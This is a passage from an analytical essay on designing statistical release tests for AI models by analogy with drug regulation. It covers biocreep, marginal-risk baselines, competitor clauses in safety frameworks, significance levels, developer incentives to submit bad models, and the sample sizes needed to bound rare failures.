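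Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated chains of 11 trials to find out how often this happens (*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, 2010). The first trial compared an effective drug with a placebo, and each of the other ten compared a new drug with one already approved. To pass, a new drug had to keep at least half the approved drug's benefit. They ran 1,000 chains for each set of assumptions and counted the chains in which a drug with little or no benefit was approved.

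Biocreep was rare as long as each drug worked equally well in every trial. Even when new drugs were much weaker on average than the first one, an ineffective drug was approved in at most 6% of chains. That figure rose to as much as 16.3% when the drugs worked for a smaller share of patients in each successive trial. The method estimates a new drug's benefit by adding its result against the comparator to the comparator's earlier result against placebo, so the estimate can include a benefit that the comparator no longer has. Recording five times as many events per trial only reduced the 16.3% to 10.2%.

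Treating the comparator's estimated benefit as exact did much more damage. Up to 48% of chains then approved an ineffective drug, and up to 36% approved a harmful one. The quality of new drugs also mattered. In one setting, no chain approved an ineffective drug when the average quality of new drugs stayed fixed, but 23% did when new drugs tended to be slightly worse than the current standard drug.

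*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that the risk may be great even if the standard treatment works equally well in every trial. The studies disagree at least partly because they define a bad outcome differently. Everson-Stewart and Emerson counted drugs that barely worked, whereas the 2015 study counted drugs that were meaningfully worse than the best one available, such as a weaker antibiotic for pneumonia. The 2015 definition suits the health assistant better because users who could have had a model that fails once in 10,000 conversations are worse off with one that fails 1.4 times in 10,000, even though both are better than no assistant.

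Badly run trials can add to the drift. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance that a worse drug passes can rise from the intended 2.5% to as much as 8–10%. That drug may then become the comparator in the next trial.

AI releases could drift more easily than drugs did in these simulations. Everson-Stewart and Emerson mostly used the approved drug with the highest estimated benefit as the comparator, whereas a developer may use its current model even if an earlier one was safer. But AI models generally improve, so sustained drift needs some opposing pressure, such as a switch to smaller models that cost less to run.

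### Four baselines for AI

The model in service is one of several possible baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), lists four: human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds relative to one of these baselines, while its absolute risk is its total risk.

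The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Suppose the health assistant's successor fails 1.2 times in 10,000 conversations. The table compares the successor with four baselines, using invented failure rates.

| Baseline | Failures per 10,000 conversations | The successor's effect, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses on a telephone advice line | 0.8 | 400 more failures |
| No assistant | 1.5 | 300 fewer |
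| The company's current model | 1.0 | 200 more |
| A competitor's model | 2.0 | 800 fewer |

If a developer could choose its baseline after seeing these figures, it could truthfully call the successor safer. Someone therefore has to fix the baseline in advance, as with the margin.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates two kinds of baseline for catastrophic risks. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen find that developers don't consistently specify which one they use, and warn that with a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

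Suppose a developer may release any model that adds less than one successful weapons attack every 200 years. With a post-AI baseline, each new model is measured against the risk that earlier models have already created, so twenty releases could together add almost one attack every ten years without any of them breaking the rule. Measured against a world before AI, the twentieth model would be at nearly twenty times the limit.

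Some companies use an old baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline, and Anthropic defines its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. But both companies' rules also let them take competitors into account when deciding what to do about a dangerous model.

### Competitor clauses

At least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models, according to Williams and colleagues. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Such a clause could let a company weaken its safeguards because a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

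OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, and Fortune reported that it drew criticism. OpenAI promises that, before changing its requirements, it will confirm that the risk landscape has really changed and assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. That last promise offers limited protection, because the least careful company still sets the standard if every other company stays only slightly ahead of it.

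Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Taken literally, this test implies that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would be critical.

Anthropic's clause has changed several times. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency" and required consultation with governments. From October 2024 it covered any competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The current policy requires a report if Anthropic uses the risks from other developers' models to justify a decision when the industry's overall risk is high. The report must cover how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected the decision, and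 what Anthropic did to encourage regulation.

But the current policy also commits Anthropic to delay its highly capable models if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay would last until Anthropic, as far as it can tell, matches or exceeds their overall standard.

#### When another dangerous model adds no risk

The argument for weakening safeguards is that once a dangerous model is available, a second one with the same capabilities adds little risk. Williams and colleagues reply that total risk stays the same only under certain conditions, which depend on the type of harm.

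The argument mostly fails for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose a competitor's health assistant fails in three of every 10,000 conversations, and the developer lets its own failure rate rise from one to three to match. Its 10 million daily conversations then produce 3,000 failures instead of 1,000, and the competitor's failures don't offset the extra 2,000.

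For deliberate misuse, attackers must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. Take the earlier invented case of 100 would-be attackers a year, of whom 5% succeed if no safeguard stops them. A competitor releases an equally capable model without safeguards, and 70 of the attackers use it, causing 3.5 successful attacks a year. The other 30 don't realise that it would help them, or can't run it, and try a better-known model whose safeguards stop 99% of them. If its developer removed those safeguards, successful attacks would rise from about 3.5 a year to 5.

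Each additional model adds to the risk of loss of control. In an example from Williams and colleagues, two models that each carry a 1% risk could together double the probability, and if several escaped, they might make each other more dangerous.

A company would also have to know what its competitor's model can do and how good that model's safeguards are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether its own model had definitively crossed the relevant threshold. A company is unlikely to be more certain about a competitor's model, particularly when competitors keep some of their safeguards secret.

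### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's Code of Practice allows a different kind of comparison. Under its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer can skip some requirements if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. For instance, it doesn't need independent external evaluators to test the model for that risk. The new model must meet three conditions:

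- The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. (A higher score here means more dangerous capabilities.) The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reasonable grounds, that would suggest a material increase in the risk.

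This is essentially a non-inferiority rule, with a margin that the Code describes as "negligible" for benchmark scores and "material" for risk, without giving a number for either. The rule is also more lenient about ignorance than a drug trial. A developer can meet two of the three conditions partly by not knowing of a problem, whereas a company that knows little about its new drug can't rule out that it is worse than the existing one by more than the margin. To compensate, the Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty about benchmark scores and differences between the models.

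The Code seems to prevent a long chain of comparisons. A reference model must normally have been through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. A model that skipped part of the assessment because it resembled another model therefore shouldn't become the reference for the next one. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped parts of the assessment.

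As an exception, any model already on the market when the safety chapter came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

#### Medical devices and French railways

US medical-device law has a similar exception but allows a chain of comparisons. A manufacturer can get many devices cleared by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale (the predicate). The predicate may have been cleared in the same way, and the chain can lead back to devices that didn't have to pass a review before sale because they were sold before the modern law took effect in 1976.

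Clinical trials of devices can also form chains, in which manufacturers test each generation of stents or valves only against the previous one. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns that this can lead to biocreep, a gradual loss of efficacy over generations. Trials comparing such products often allowed a relative margin above 1.5. If each of three successive generations were worse by a factor of 1.5, the rate of bad outcomes would rise to about 3.4 times its original level.

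European transport regulation has a stricter principle, *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "globally at least as good". As Williams and colleagues describe it, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. "Globally" means that a railway may accept more risk in one part of the system if it reduces the risk elsewhere by at least as much.

GAMAB has a margin of zero and compares a new system with the state of the art, which need not be the operator's own last system. The standard can therefore only rise in principle. But no test can confirm a margin of exactly zero, so an assessor must either demand that the new system be clearly better or tolerate some uncertainty, which could allow a little drift.

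### For and against marginal risk

The main practical argument for using marginal risk is that it is easier to measure. Evaluators can test whether a model helps people more than existing tools do, even if they can't estimate the absolute risk of a catastrophe. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a framework for replacing an existing process with AI, points out that evaluators often can't establish the right answers needed to score the AI and the existing process separately, because outcomes are delayed, unknowable or expensive to check. They can instead compare the two with each other.

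The other argument is that withholding a model that adds no risk prevents no harm and denies users any benefits. This is convincing for a model that explains chemistry no better than a textbook. It is also fairly convincing when a dangerous model's weights are already public, since nobody can recall them, although the conditions about switching and combining models still apply.

The argument is much weaker as a rule for a whole industry. If ten developers each release a dangerous model because the other nine will, each can correctly say that its own refusal would change little. But if all ten refused, none of the models would be available. A developer can also split one large increase in risk into several small ones by releasing models more often, and a rule that compares each model only with the previous one would allow all of them.

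Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. But some courts would hold every mine liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for the death. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor has killed more people.

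These objections mostly concern moving baselines. Measuring marginal risk against a fixed baseline is still a comparison, but it shows the total when many small increases add up.

### Stopping the drift

If every release of the health assistant had to have a failure rate no more than 20% above that of the model that failed once in 10,000 conversations, no release's true failure rate could exceed 1.2 in 10,000 unless it passed the test by mistake. This would hold however many releases there were. *A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends basing the margin for drugs at least partly on the comparator's original trials against placebo.

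AI developers are better placed than drug companies to use a fixed baseline. Biocreep was most common in the simulations when an old drug no longer worked as well as it once had. A developer that keeps its old model can run both it and the new one on this month's conversations, so it doesn't need to assume that a failure rate measured years ago still holds. Recreating a world without AI is much harder, because even people who don't use a model during a test may have learned from one beforehand.

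A fixed baseline can become too lenient as models improve. If the assistant's failure rate fell to one in 50,000, a rule based on the original model would let the next release fail six times as often. The 2015 biocreep study recommends using the best available treatment as the comparator. For the assistant, that would mean tightening the baseline after each improvement and never loosening it. But if one model achieved a very low failure rate by sending nearly everyone to a doctor, every later model would have to match that rate.

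An absolute ceiling, such as the proposed limit of one in 100,000, also stops drift. But the assistant's current model fails ten times as often as that limit allows, so the ceiling alone would block a successor that halved the number of failures. A regulator could require each release to be better than the last until one met the ceiling, and only then allow a margin. For catastrophic risks, a ceiling brings back the problem of measuring absolute risk.

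A cumulative budget limits the total increase over many releases. With a budget of 20%, a release that was 8% worse would leave about 11% for all later ones. For a single developer, this works the same way as a fixed baseline. A budget is more useful for limiting the combined risk from several developers, which separate limits can't do if the number of developers keeps growing. If the acceptable total were one extra attack every 200 years, ten developers could each have a share of one every 2,000 years.

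More modestly, Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. A company can take the first two steps alone, but it can't hold its competitors to a shared risk budget. Someone with authority over all of them would have to set the budget and decide how much of it to give a new developer.

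## Choosing the error rates of the test

With the limit, margin and baseline fixed, someone still has to choose the significance level, α, which sets the trade-off between false passes and false blocks. Suppose evaluators can run 1 million test conversations with the health assistant's successor, and the limit is one failure in 100,000. A model exactly at the limit would fail 10 times on average. The evaluators have to choose the most failures a model can have and still pass.

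| Most failures allowed | Chance of passing a model at the limit (α) | Chance of blocking a model that fails half as often |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 22% | 13% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 38% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 56% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 96% |

Only a larger test can lower both error rates at once. With 1 million conversations, evaluators who want α below 5% can allow at most four failures, which will block more than half of the successors that fail only once in 200,000 conversations. Anyone can calculate the table, but choosing a row requires a view on how much worse one error is than the other.

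### How 5% became the convention

Most researchers use a 5% significance level by default instead of choosing error rates for their own test. Peden and Sprenger (2021), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Economics*, credit the modern theory of testing mainly to Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. Fisher popularised the cutoff of one in 20 in his 1925 textbook for research workers, and called it convenient. In 1933, Neyman and Pearson analysed the trade-off between false positives and false negatives, and left the balance to the investigator.

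Drug trials use fixed significance levels. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) traces the customary values to manufacturing. Rejecting a good batch there does much less harm than rejecting an effective drug for a fatal disease.

The 5% level implies quite an extreme judgement. A 5% test blocks a model only just below the limit about 95% of the time. Tetenov (2014) notes in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* that a 5% level can be right for a regulator who minimises the worst expected loss and considers any false pass 19 times as bad as any false block. For a 1% level, the ratio is 99.

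### The FDA's move from two trials to one

The FDA's standard for new drugs used to be much stricter than 5%. From the 1960s it generally asked for two successful trials, according to BioPharma Dive. Each had to be significant at the 5% level in a test for differences in either direction, which gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. *Beyond the Two-Trials Rule* (2023) explains that the drug's chance of succeeding in two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

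If chance were the only source of error, one large trial would be better than two. If each of two trials has 90% power, an effective drug succeeds in both 81% of the time. In a single trial with the patients from both and a significance level of 1 in 1,600, it would succeed about 91% of the time. But a second trial can expose a flaw in the first, as long as it doesn't share the flaw. Two tests of the health assistant that used the same lenient graders would give much less protection than a 1 in 1,600 error rate implies.

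The FDA had long been relaxing this standard. In 1997 Congress allowed it to approve drugs based on one trial plus confirmatory evidence. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* found that the share of approvals with at least two pivotal trials (the main trials behind an application) fell from 80.6% in 1995–1997 to 52.8% in 2015–2017.

On February 18, 2026, FDA commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, then a senior FDA official, announced that one pivotal trial with confirmatory evidence was now the default. The law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *One and Done* that companies previously had to convince the FDA that they didn't need a second trial, whereas now the FDA must decide to ask for one. A second trial typically costs $50 million to $500 million and adds two to four years. The policy is not in formal guidance, so the FDA could reverse it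 at any time.

Former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy, Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. The advocacy group Public Citizen objected that Makary and Prasad had predicted a surge in drug development without citing evidence.

If the one trial only has to meet the usual 2.5% level, an ineffective drug has a 1 in 40 chance of succeeding in it, forty times higher than under the two-trial rule. The confirmatory evidence should lower that chance, but it's hard to know by how much, because the evidence can come from animal studies or patient registries, which don't have an error rate to multiply by 1 in 40.

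### The FDA's draft on Bayesian methods

Patients would probably care less about α than about the chance that a drug that passed is bad, which also depends on how many bad drugs companies submit. A Bayesian analysis estimates that chance by starting with a prior, a probability based on what people knew before the trial, and updating it with the results.

In January 2026 the agency published a draft guidance, the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. Under the draft, a trial can succeed if

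Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the drug's true effect, a is the smallest effect that would count as a benefit, and c is the required probability. If the analysis gives a 98% probability that the drug works, there is a 2% probability that it doesn't, and someone has to decide whether 2% is low enough for that disease.

Under the draft, a company can choose c by keeping the trial's error rate at the usual 2.5%, by interpreting the probability directly, or by minimising the expected loss from both kinds of error. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that companies will have to justify their success criteria and priors explicitly. The draft is not binding, and conventional trials still almost always use 2.5%.

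An AI gate could use the same rule and pass a model if the probability that its failure rate is below the limit is greater than c. But the developer and the regulator might start from very different priors. The developer would point to the good record of its earlier models, while the regulator might prefer what the FDA calls a sceptical prior, perhaps because several similar products had failed.

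### Choosing α to minimise harm

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, work out what α would be if the FDA minimised the expected harm to patients. Let q be the probability that a drug doesn't work, h₁ the harm to each patient if the FDA approves a drug that doesn't work, h₂ the harm to each patient if it rejects one that does, and β the chance of rejecting a drug that works. For each patient with the disease:

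Expected harm = q × α × h₁ + (1 − q) × β × h₂

The first term is the harm from false approvals and the second is the harm from false rejections. The method also counts harm during the trial, because some participants take a useless drug with side effects while other patients wait for a useful one. It then chooses α and the size of the trial together to make the total as small as possible. For a trial of a given size, the best level is

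α = Φ(ln(r)/s − s/2)

where r = (1 − q)h₂ / (q × h₁). This is the ratio of the two harms, weighted by the chance that each error can arise. The strength of the trial, s, is the number of standard errors by which an effective drug should beat the placebo on average. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. The best α rises if a false rejection does more harm or if the drug is more likely to work.

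In the 2015 version, Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated the harms from US data on death and disability, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They assumed that half of all tested drugs work.

| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of a false approval (h₁) | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Harm of a false rejection (h₂) | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Best number of patients in each group | 1,027 | 2,414 |
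| Best α | 27.9% | 1.2% |

The published version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The FDA's usual 2.5% would therefore be far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer.

The result for pancreatic cancer makes sense because patients who will soon die without an effective drug lose much more if the FDA rejects one that works than if they try one that doesn't.

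The result for prostate cancer is less robust because it assumes an unusually large trial. With 1,345 patients in each group, enough to give a conventional test 90% power, the same formula gives an α of about 4%, so 2.5% would be slightly too strict.

#### What an AI gate lacks

This approach is better than a convention because people can see and dispute its inputs. But the results are very sensitive to those inputs. If the probability that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the best α rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, which means an ineffective drug would be more likely than not to pass. The best α rises partly because the best trial becomes smaller.

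Drug regulators can estimate that probability from records of many earlier drugs. Nobody has a comparable record of how many frontier models exceed a given limit, because there are few such models and no agreed limit. The data on death and disability also have no equivalent for the harm that a model might do by helping someone build a weapon. If estimates of that harm differ by a factor of 1,000, r does too.

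The health assistant is an easier case. Suppose its successor fails either twice as often as the current model or only once in 200,000 conversations. Releasing the bad version would cause 1,000 extra failures a day, and blocking the good one would leave 950 a day that could have been avoided. These errors are about equally harmful, so the 19-to-1 ratio implied by a 5% level would be hard to defend unless bad versions were much more common than good ones.

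The share of bad versions may depend on α. Montazerhodjat and Lo treat the share of ineffective drugs as fixed, but a lenient test gives companies a reason to submit worse drugs.

### Why a lenient test attracts bad models

Suppose a developer knows that its model is above the limit. Testing costs C, and the developer makes a profit of R (before subtracting C) if the model passes. The developer gains on average by applying if

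α × R > C

To deter a developer from submitting a model it knows should fail, the regulator must keep α, the probability that such a model passes, below C/R, the cost of the test divided by the value of the release. If the test costs $1 million and the release is worth $1 billion, α must be below 1 in 1,000. At the conventional 5%, the developer's expected return on a $1 million test would be $50 million.

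In *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016), Tetenov proposed setting α for drugs and other innovations low enough that applying is unprofitable for bad applicants. The regulator then doesn't have to know what share of applicants are bad. He calculated that an α of about 15% would be low enough for an average late-stage drug trial, so the usual 2.5% is stricter than necessary for an average drug.

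*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) calculates what a company would expect to gain by testing a drug that it knew to be no better than a placebo, assuming that the trials cost $50 million in total.

| Profit if approved | Success in two trials (α = 1 in 1,600) | One trial at a stricter level (α = 1 in 200) | Success in either of two trials (α ≈ 1 in 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
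| $1 billion | −$49 million | −$45 million | −$1 million |
| $10 billion | −$44 million | $0 | $444 million |
| $100 billion | $13 million | $450 million | $4.9 billion |

The last column has some precedent in the FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one significant trial and one non-significant trial. Bates and colleagues worry that the much looser levels from the harm-minimising approach would encourage companies to test unpromising drugs, which would produce too many false approvals.

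The FDA's new default drops one trial, which raises α and lowers C. Under the two-trial rule, with the trials together costing $50 million, a placebo was worth testing only if approval would bring in more than $80 billion. With one $25 million trial that a placebo has a 2.5% chance of passing, and ignoring the confirmatory evidence, that threshold falls to $1 billion.

However, The Cancer Letter points out that an ineffective drug usually has to pass an earlier trial, often at a 10% level, before it reaches a late-stage trial. At that level, its chance of passing both is 10% × 2.5%, or 0.25%. That would raise the $1 billion to $10 billion, even before counting the cost of the earlier trial.

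#### What a developer's decision to apply reveals

The same reasoning gives a limit on how many of the models that pass are bad. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, derive it for developers that are unsure whether their product is good:

1. A developer pays for the test only if it expects to gain, so its chance of passing must be at least C/R.
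2. The chance that its model is bad and still passes is at most α.
3. The chance that a model that has passed is bad is therefore at most α ÷ (C/R), or αR/C.

If α is a quarter of C/R, at most 25% of the models that pass are bad. For the $1 million test and the $1 billion release, α is then 1 in 4,000. The regulator doesn't need its own prior, because the developer's willingness to pay for the test shows that it thinks its model has a reasonable chance. If developers are overconfident, the result still holds on average as long as they don't lose money overall.

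Bates and colleagues suggest 25% for drugs because rejecting an effective drug usually does more harm than approving a useless one. They also conclude that the two-trial rule was too strict for drugs worth $1 billion to $10 billion. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, 25% would be far too high.

#### How well the argument fits AI

Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits things that discourage companies from selling bad drugs, such as lawsuits, damage to their reputation and insurers who refuse to pay. These apply to AI developers too, though probably less strongly when users can't tell that a model caused the harm. A company is also rarely certain that its product is bad.

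In other ways AI developers have more reason to gamble. By the time a developer applies, it has already paid to train the model, so only the cost of the test can deter it. Bad candidates may also be plentiful. Drug companies abandon an estimated 30,000 candidates for every drug they submit to a late-stage trial, and an AI developer can make many versions of a model with slight changes to its training.

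A regulator could raise C instead of lowering α, for instance by requiring a deposit that the developer loses if the model fails the test. If a release is worth $1 billion and α is 5%, the test and deposit together would have to cost more than $50 million to deter developers from submitting bad models. A large company with a good model could afford this, but a small one might be kept out. Making developers pay for harm after release would instead reduce R, and only for bad models.

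### Repeated attempts

A developer whose model fails the test may be able to try again. If the model is exactly at the limit, α is 5% and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in k attempts is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

If a test has a 5% chance of passing a model whose failure probability is too high, a developer that can keep retrying has a 23% chance of getting such a model through at least once in five independent attempts, 40% in ten and 64% in twenty.

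Drug law has had the same weakness. According to *Should the two‐trial paradigm still be the gold standard in drug assessment?*, the FDA never specified how many trials a company could run to get its two successes. If a company runs five trials of an ineffective drug, the chance of at least two successes is about 1 in 170, compared with 1 in 1,600 if it runs only two. *Regulators, Pivotal Clinical Trials, and Drug Regulation in the Age of COVID-19* reports that about half of the trials that companies submitted for 12 antidepressants between 1987 and 2004 were negative. Companies could therefore win approval despite many failures, though these failures don't show that the drugs were ineffective, since trials of effective drugs often fail too.

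If every attempt costs the full amount, a level below C/R still deters a developer that knows its model is bad, because it expects to lose money on each attempt, however many it makes. Similarly, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus conclude in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that regulators don't need to correct for multiple testing if a company's costs rise in proportion to the number of hypotheses it tests, but do need to if the costs are mostly fixed.

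Much of the cost of testing an AI model goes into building the test conversations and automatic grader, so another run may be very cheap. If a retry cost only $10,000 and passing was worth $1 billion, α, the chance that a bad model passes, would have to be below 1 in 100,000 to make retrying unprofitable. Even a high retry cost wouldn't stop an honest developer that kept paying for tests because it wrongly believed its model was good.

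Registering tests in advance prevents a developer from reporting only its successes. Before a test starts, the developer would tell the regulator which version of the model it was testing, how many conversations it would use and how many failures it would allow. It then couldn't stop early after a lucky run or change the definition of failure. Registration alone doesn't remove the temptation to manipulate results, though. In *P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani studied trials in a public registry. They found a suspicious jump in the number of results at the 5% significance threshold in late-stage trials by small companies.

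The regulator can also count attempts and make each one stricter. If it allows twenty attempts and limits a bad model's chance of passing each one to 0.25%, the model has less than a 5% chance of passing any of them. If it doesn't want to fix the number of attempts in advance, it can set the limit at 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. It is hard to decide when a revised model deserves a fresh start. A developer that has fixed a serious fault shouldn't face a stricter test because of its honesty, but a trivial change shouldn't qualify for a fresh start.

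Counting official attempts achieves little if the developer can practise on the same test conversations in private. It could try hundreds of versions and submit the one that happened to do best. An outside evaluator should therefore keep the test set secret and use new conversations for each attempt, because even a pass or fail result gives the developer some information about the conversations already used.

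Bates and colleagues suggest a more flexible arrangement, in which a company may earn more if its evidence is stronger. They measure the evidence with an e-value, a score that averages at most 1 if the product is bad. The company may earn up to the cost of its test multiplied by the score, so on average a bad product can't bring in more than the test cost. The company can keep paying for more evidence, which will raise the score of a good product but won't make a bad one profitable on average. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) applies the same framework to experiments that change as results come in. For AI, the equivalent might be a cap on the number of users that rises as the evidence improves.

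### The cost of delay

The main objection to strict levels is that people die while they wait for good products. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that the public can identify some victims of a bad drug, but that patients who die because the FDA rejected a good one end up in an "invisible graveyard". (This also affects regulators' own incentives.)

The objection applies to AI as well. Suppose evaluators wrongly block a health assistant that fails once in 200,000 conversations, and the current model stays in service for another three months. About 85,000 more people will delay urgent care as a result, and a rule based only on false passes would not account for them.

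Larger tests can also reduce false blocks, without loosening α. *The burden of the false negatives in clinical development* simulated drug development and found that raising the power of mid-stage trials from 50% to 80% increased productivity by 60.4%, while a stricter α in those trials had no meaningful advantage. The study suggests that companies lose many good drugs because their trials are too small.

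For the health assistant, a larger test would block far fewer acceptable models. At $1 per conversation, testing 1 million conversations costs $1 million, so α must be below 1 in 1,000 to deter a bad developer with $1 billion at stake. Evaluators could then allow at most one failure, and they would block 96% of models that fail half as often as the limit allows. Testing 5 million conversations costs $5 million, so α would only need to be below 1 in 200. Evaluators could then allow up to 32 failures and would block only about 7% of those models.

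The extra conversations take far less time than a second drug trial, so a strict level need not cause a long delay. This argument is weaker when harm takes time to appear, or when failures are so rare that no practical test would record enough of them.

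## How much testing a limit demands

Larger tests reduce both kinds of error, but the number of trials they need depends mainly on the limit. Suppose evaluators run the health assistant's successor through n independent conversations and find no failures. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the bound is

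p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that the successor fails less than once in 100,000 conversations, the evaluators need about 300,000 conversations without a failure. For 99% confidence, they need about 460,000.

For common failures, this takes little testing. Kaur, who credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, calculates that 299 prompts without a failure are enough for a limit of 1%. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is larger than that, but a clean run on it gives almost no evidence about rare failures. Such a run lowers the odds of a 1% failure rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 14, but it lowers the odds of a rate of 1 in 100,000 against 1 in 200,000 by only about 0.3%. After auditing eight sets of safety tests, Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare,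 catastrophic ones.

The health assistant is a manageable case. It holds 300,000 conversations every 43 minutes, and at $1 each, grading that many costs $300,000.

### When the test finds some failures

A test that allows no failures is the smallest possible test for a given limit, but it blocks most good models. A successor that fails once in 200,000 conversations, half as often as the limit allows, has a 22% chance of completing 300,000 without a failure.

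Evaluators can allow a few failures if they run more trials. The exact binomial bound is the failure rate p at which the chance of seeing k failures or fewer in n trials is 5%:

P(k or fewer failures in n trials, given p) = 5%

With k = 0, this is the rule above. The bound is about 4.7/n with one failure, 10.5/n with five, and 17/n with ten. The table shows how many trials each limit requires at 95% confidence.

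| Limit | No failures allowed | 1 allowed | 5 allowed | 10 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 10,500 | 17,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 1.05 million | 1.7 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million | 105 million | 170 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 10.5 billion | 17 billion |
| *Chance of passing a model that fails half as often as the limit* | *22%* | *31%* | *57%* | *77%* |

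Before the test starts, the evaluators have to decide how many failures they will allow. Suppose they plan for 300,000 conversations with no failures, see one failure, and extend the test to 474,000. A model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it could pass at either stage.

### Showing that a dangerous capability is absent

The same mathematics applies when a failure means that a model succeeds at something dangerous, such as planning the synthesis of a nerve agent. One success is enough to show that a model can do this, but showing that it can't is harder. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as the same kind of one-sided test as a release gate. Evaluators can call the capability absent, meaning that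 the model's success rate is below some threshold, only if the model succeeds so rarely in n independent trials that they can reject a rate at or above that threshold.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also use the sequential probability ratio test, which lets evaluators check results as they arrive without inflating the error rate. Evaluators choose two failure rates and track how many times more likely the results so far are under the lower rate than under the higher one. For the health assistant, the rates might be the limit of 1 in 100,000 and a clearly acceptable 1 in a million. The ratio starts at 1. Each conversation without a failure multiplies it by about 1.000009, and each failure divides it by about 10. If the model passes when the ratio reaches 20, a model at the limit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever passing.

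The successor would pass after about 333,000 conversations with no failures, and each failure would add about 256,000 to that number. The evaluators could also block a model when the ratio falls to one tenth. The current model, which fails once in 10,000 conversations, would then usually be blocked at its second failure, after about 20,000 conversations.

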